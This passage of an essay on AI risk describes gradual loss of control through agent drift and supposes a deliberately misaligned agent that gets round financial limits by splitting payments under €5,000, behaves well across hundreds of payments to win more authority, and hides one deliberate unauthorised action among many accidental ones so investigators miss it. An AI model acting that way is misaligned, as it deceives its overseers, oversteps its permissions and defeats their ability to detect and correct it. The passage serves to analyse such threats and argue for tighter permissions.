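None of the five premises requires an AI system to have harmful goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its account, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a catastrophe. The wholesaler's agent pays split invoices because its log contains earlier ones. A thousand such agents could leave an industry unable to explain or replace its own procedures, even if none of them planned it.

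If an AI system did intend harm, unnoticed drift would help it. It might already have broad permissions, so it wouldn't need to attract attention by asking for them. It could also exploit existing bad habits. At the wholesaler, for example, an agent that wanted to move a large sum could split it into payments under €5,000, which would look like all the others.

A clean record would offer little protection against an agent that behaves well until it has enough authority. Such an agent could easily make 400 correct payments first, and those payments would not show what it will do with the authority. People would be giving it more latitude for behaviour it had chosen in order to get that latitude.

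Drift also makes deliberate misconduct harder to detect. Suppose a company's logs show 200 unauthorised actions a month. Misread instructions and outdated permissions account for 199 of them, and the other comes from an agent deliberately getting around its limits. An investigator with time to examine only 20 has a one-in-ten chance of examining the deliberate case, and may mistake it for another harmless misunderstanding after seeing so many. If the company had corrected its rules and permissions until only five unauthorised actions a month remained, the investigator could examine all five closely.
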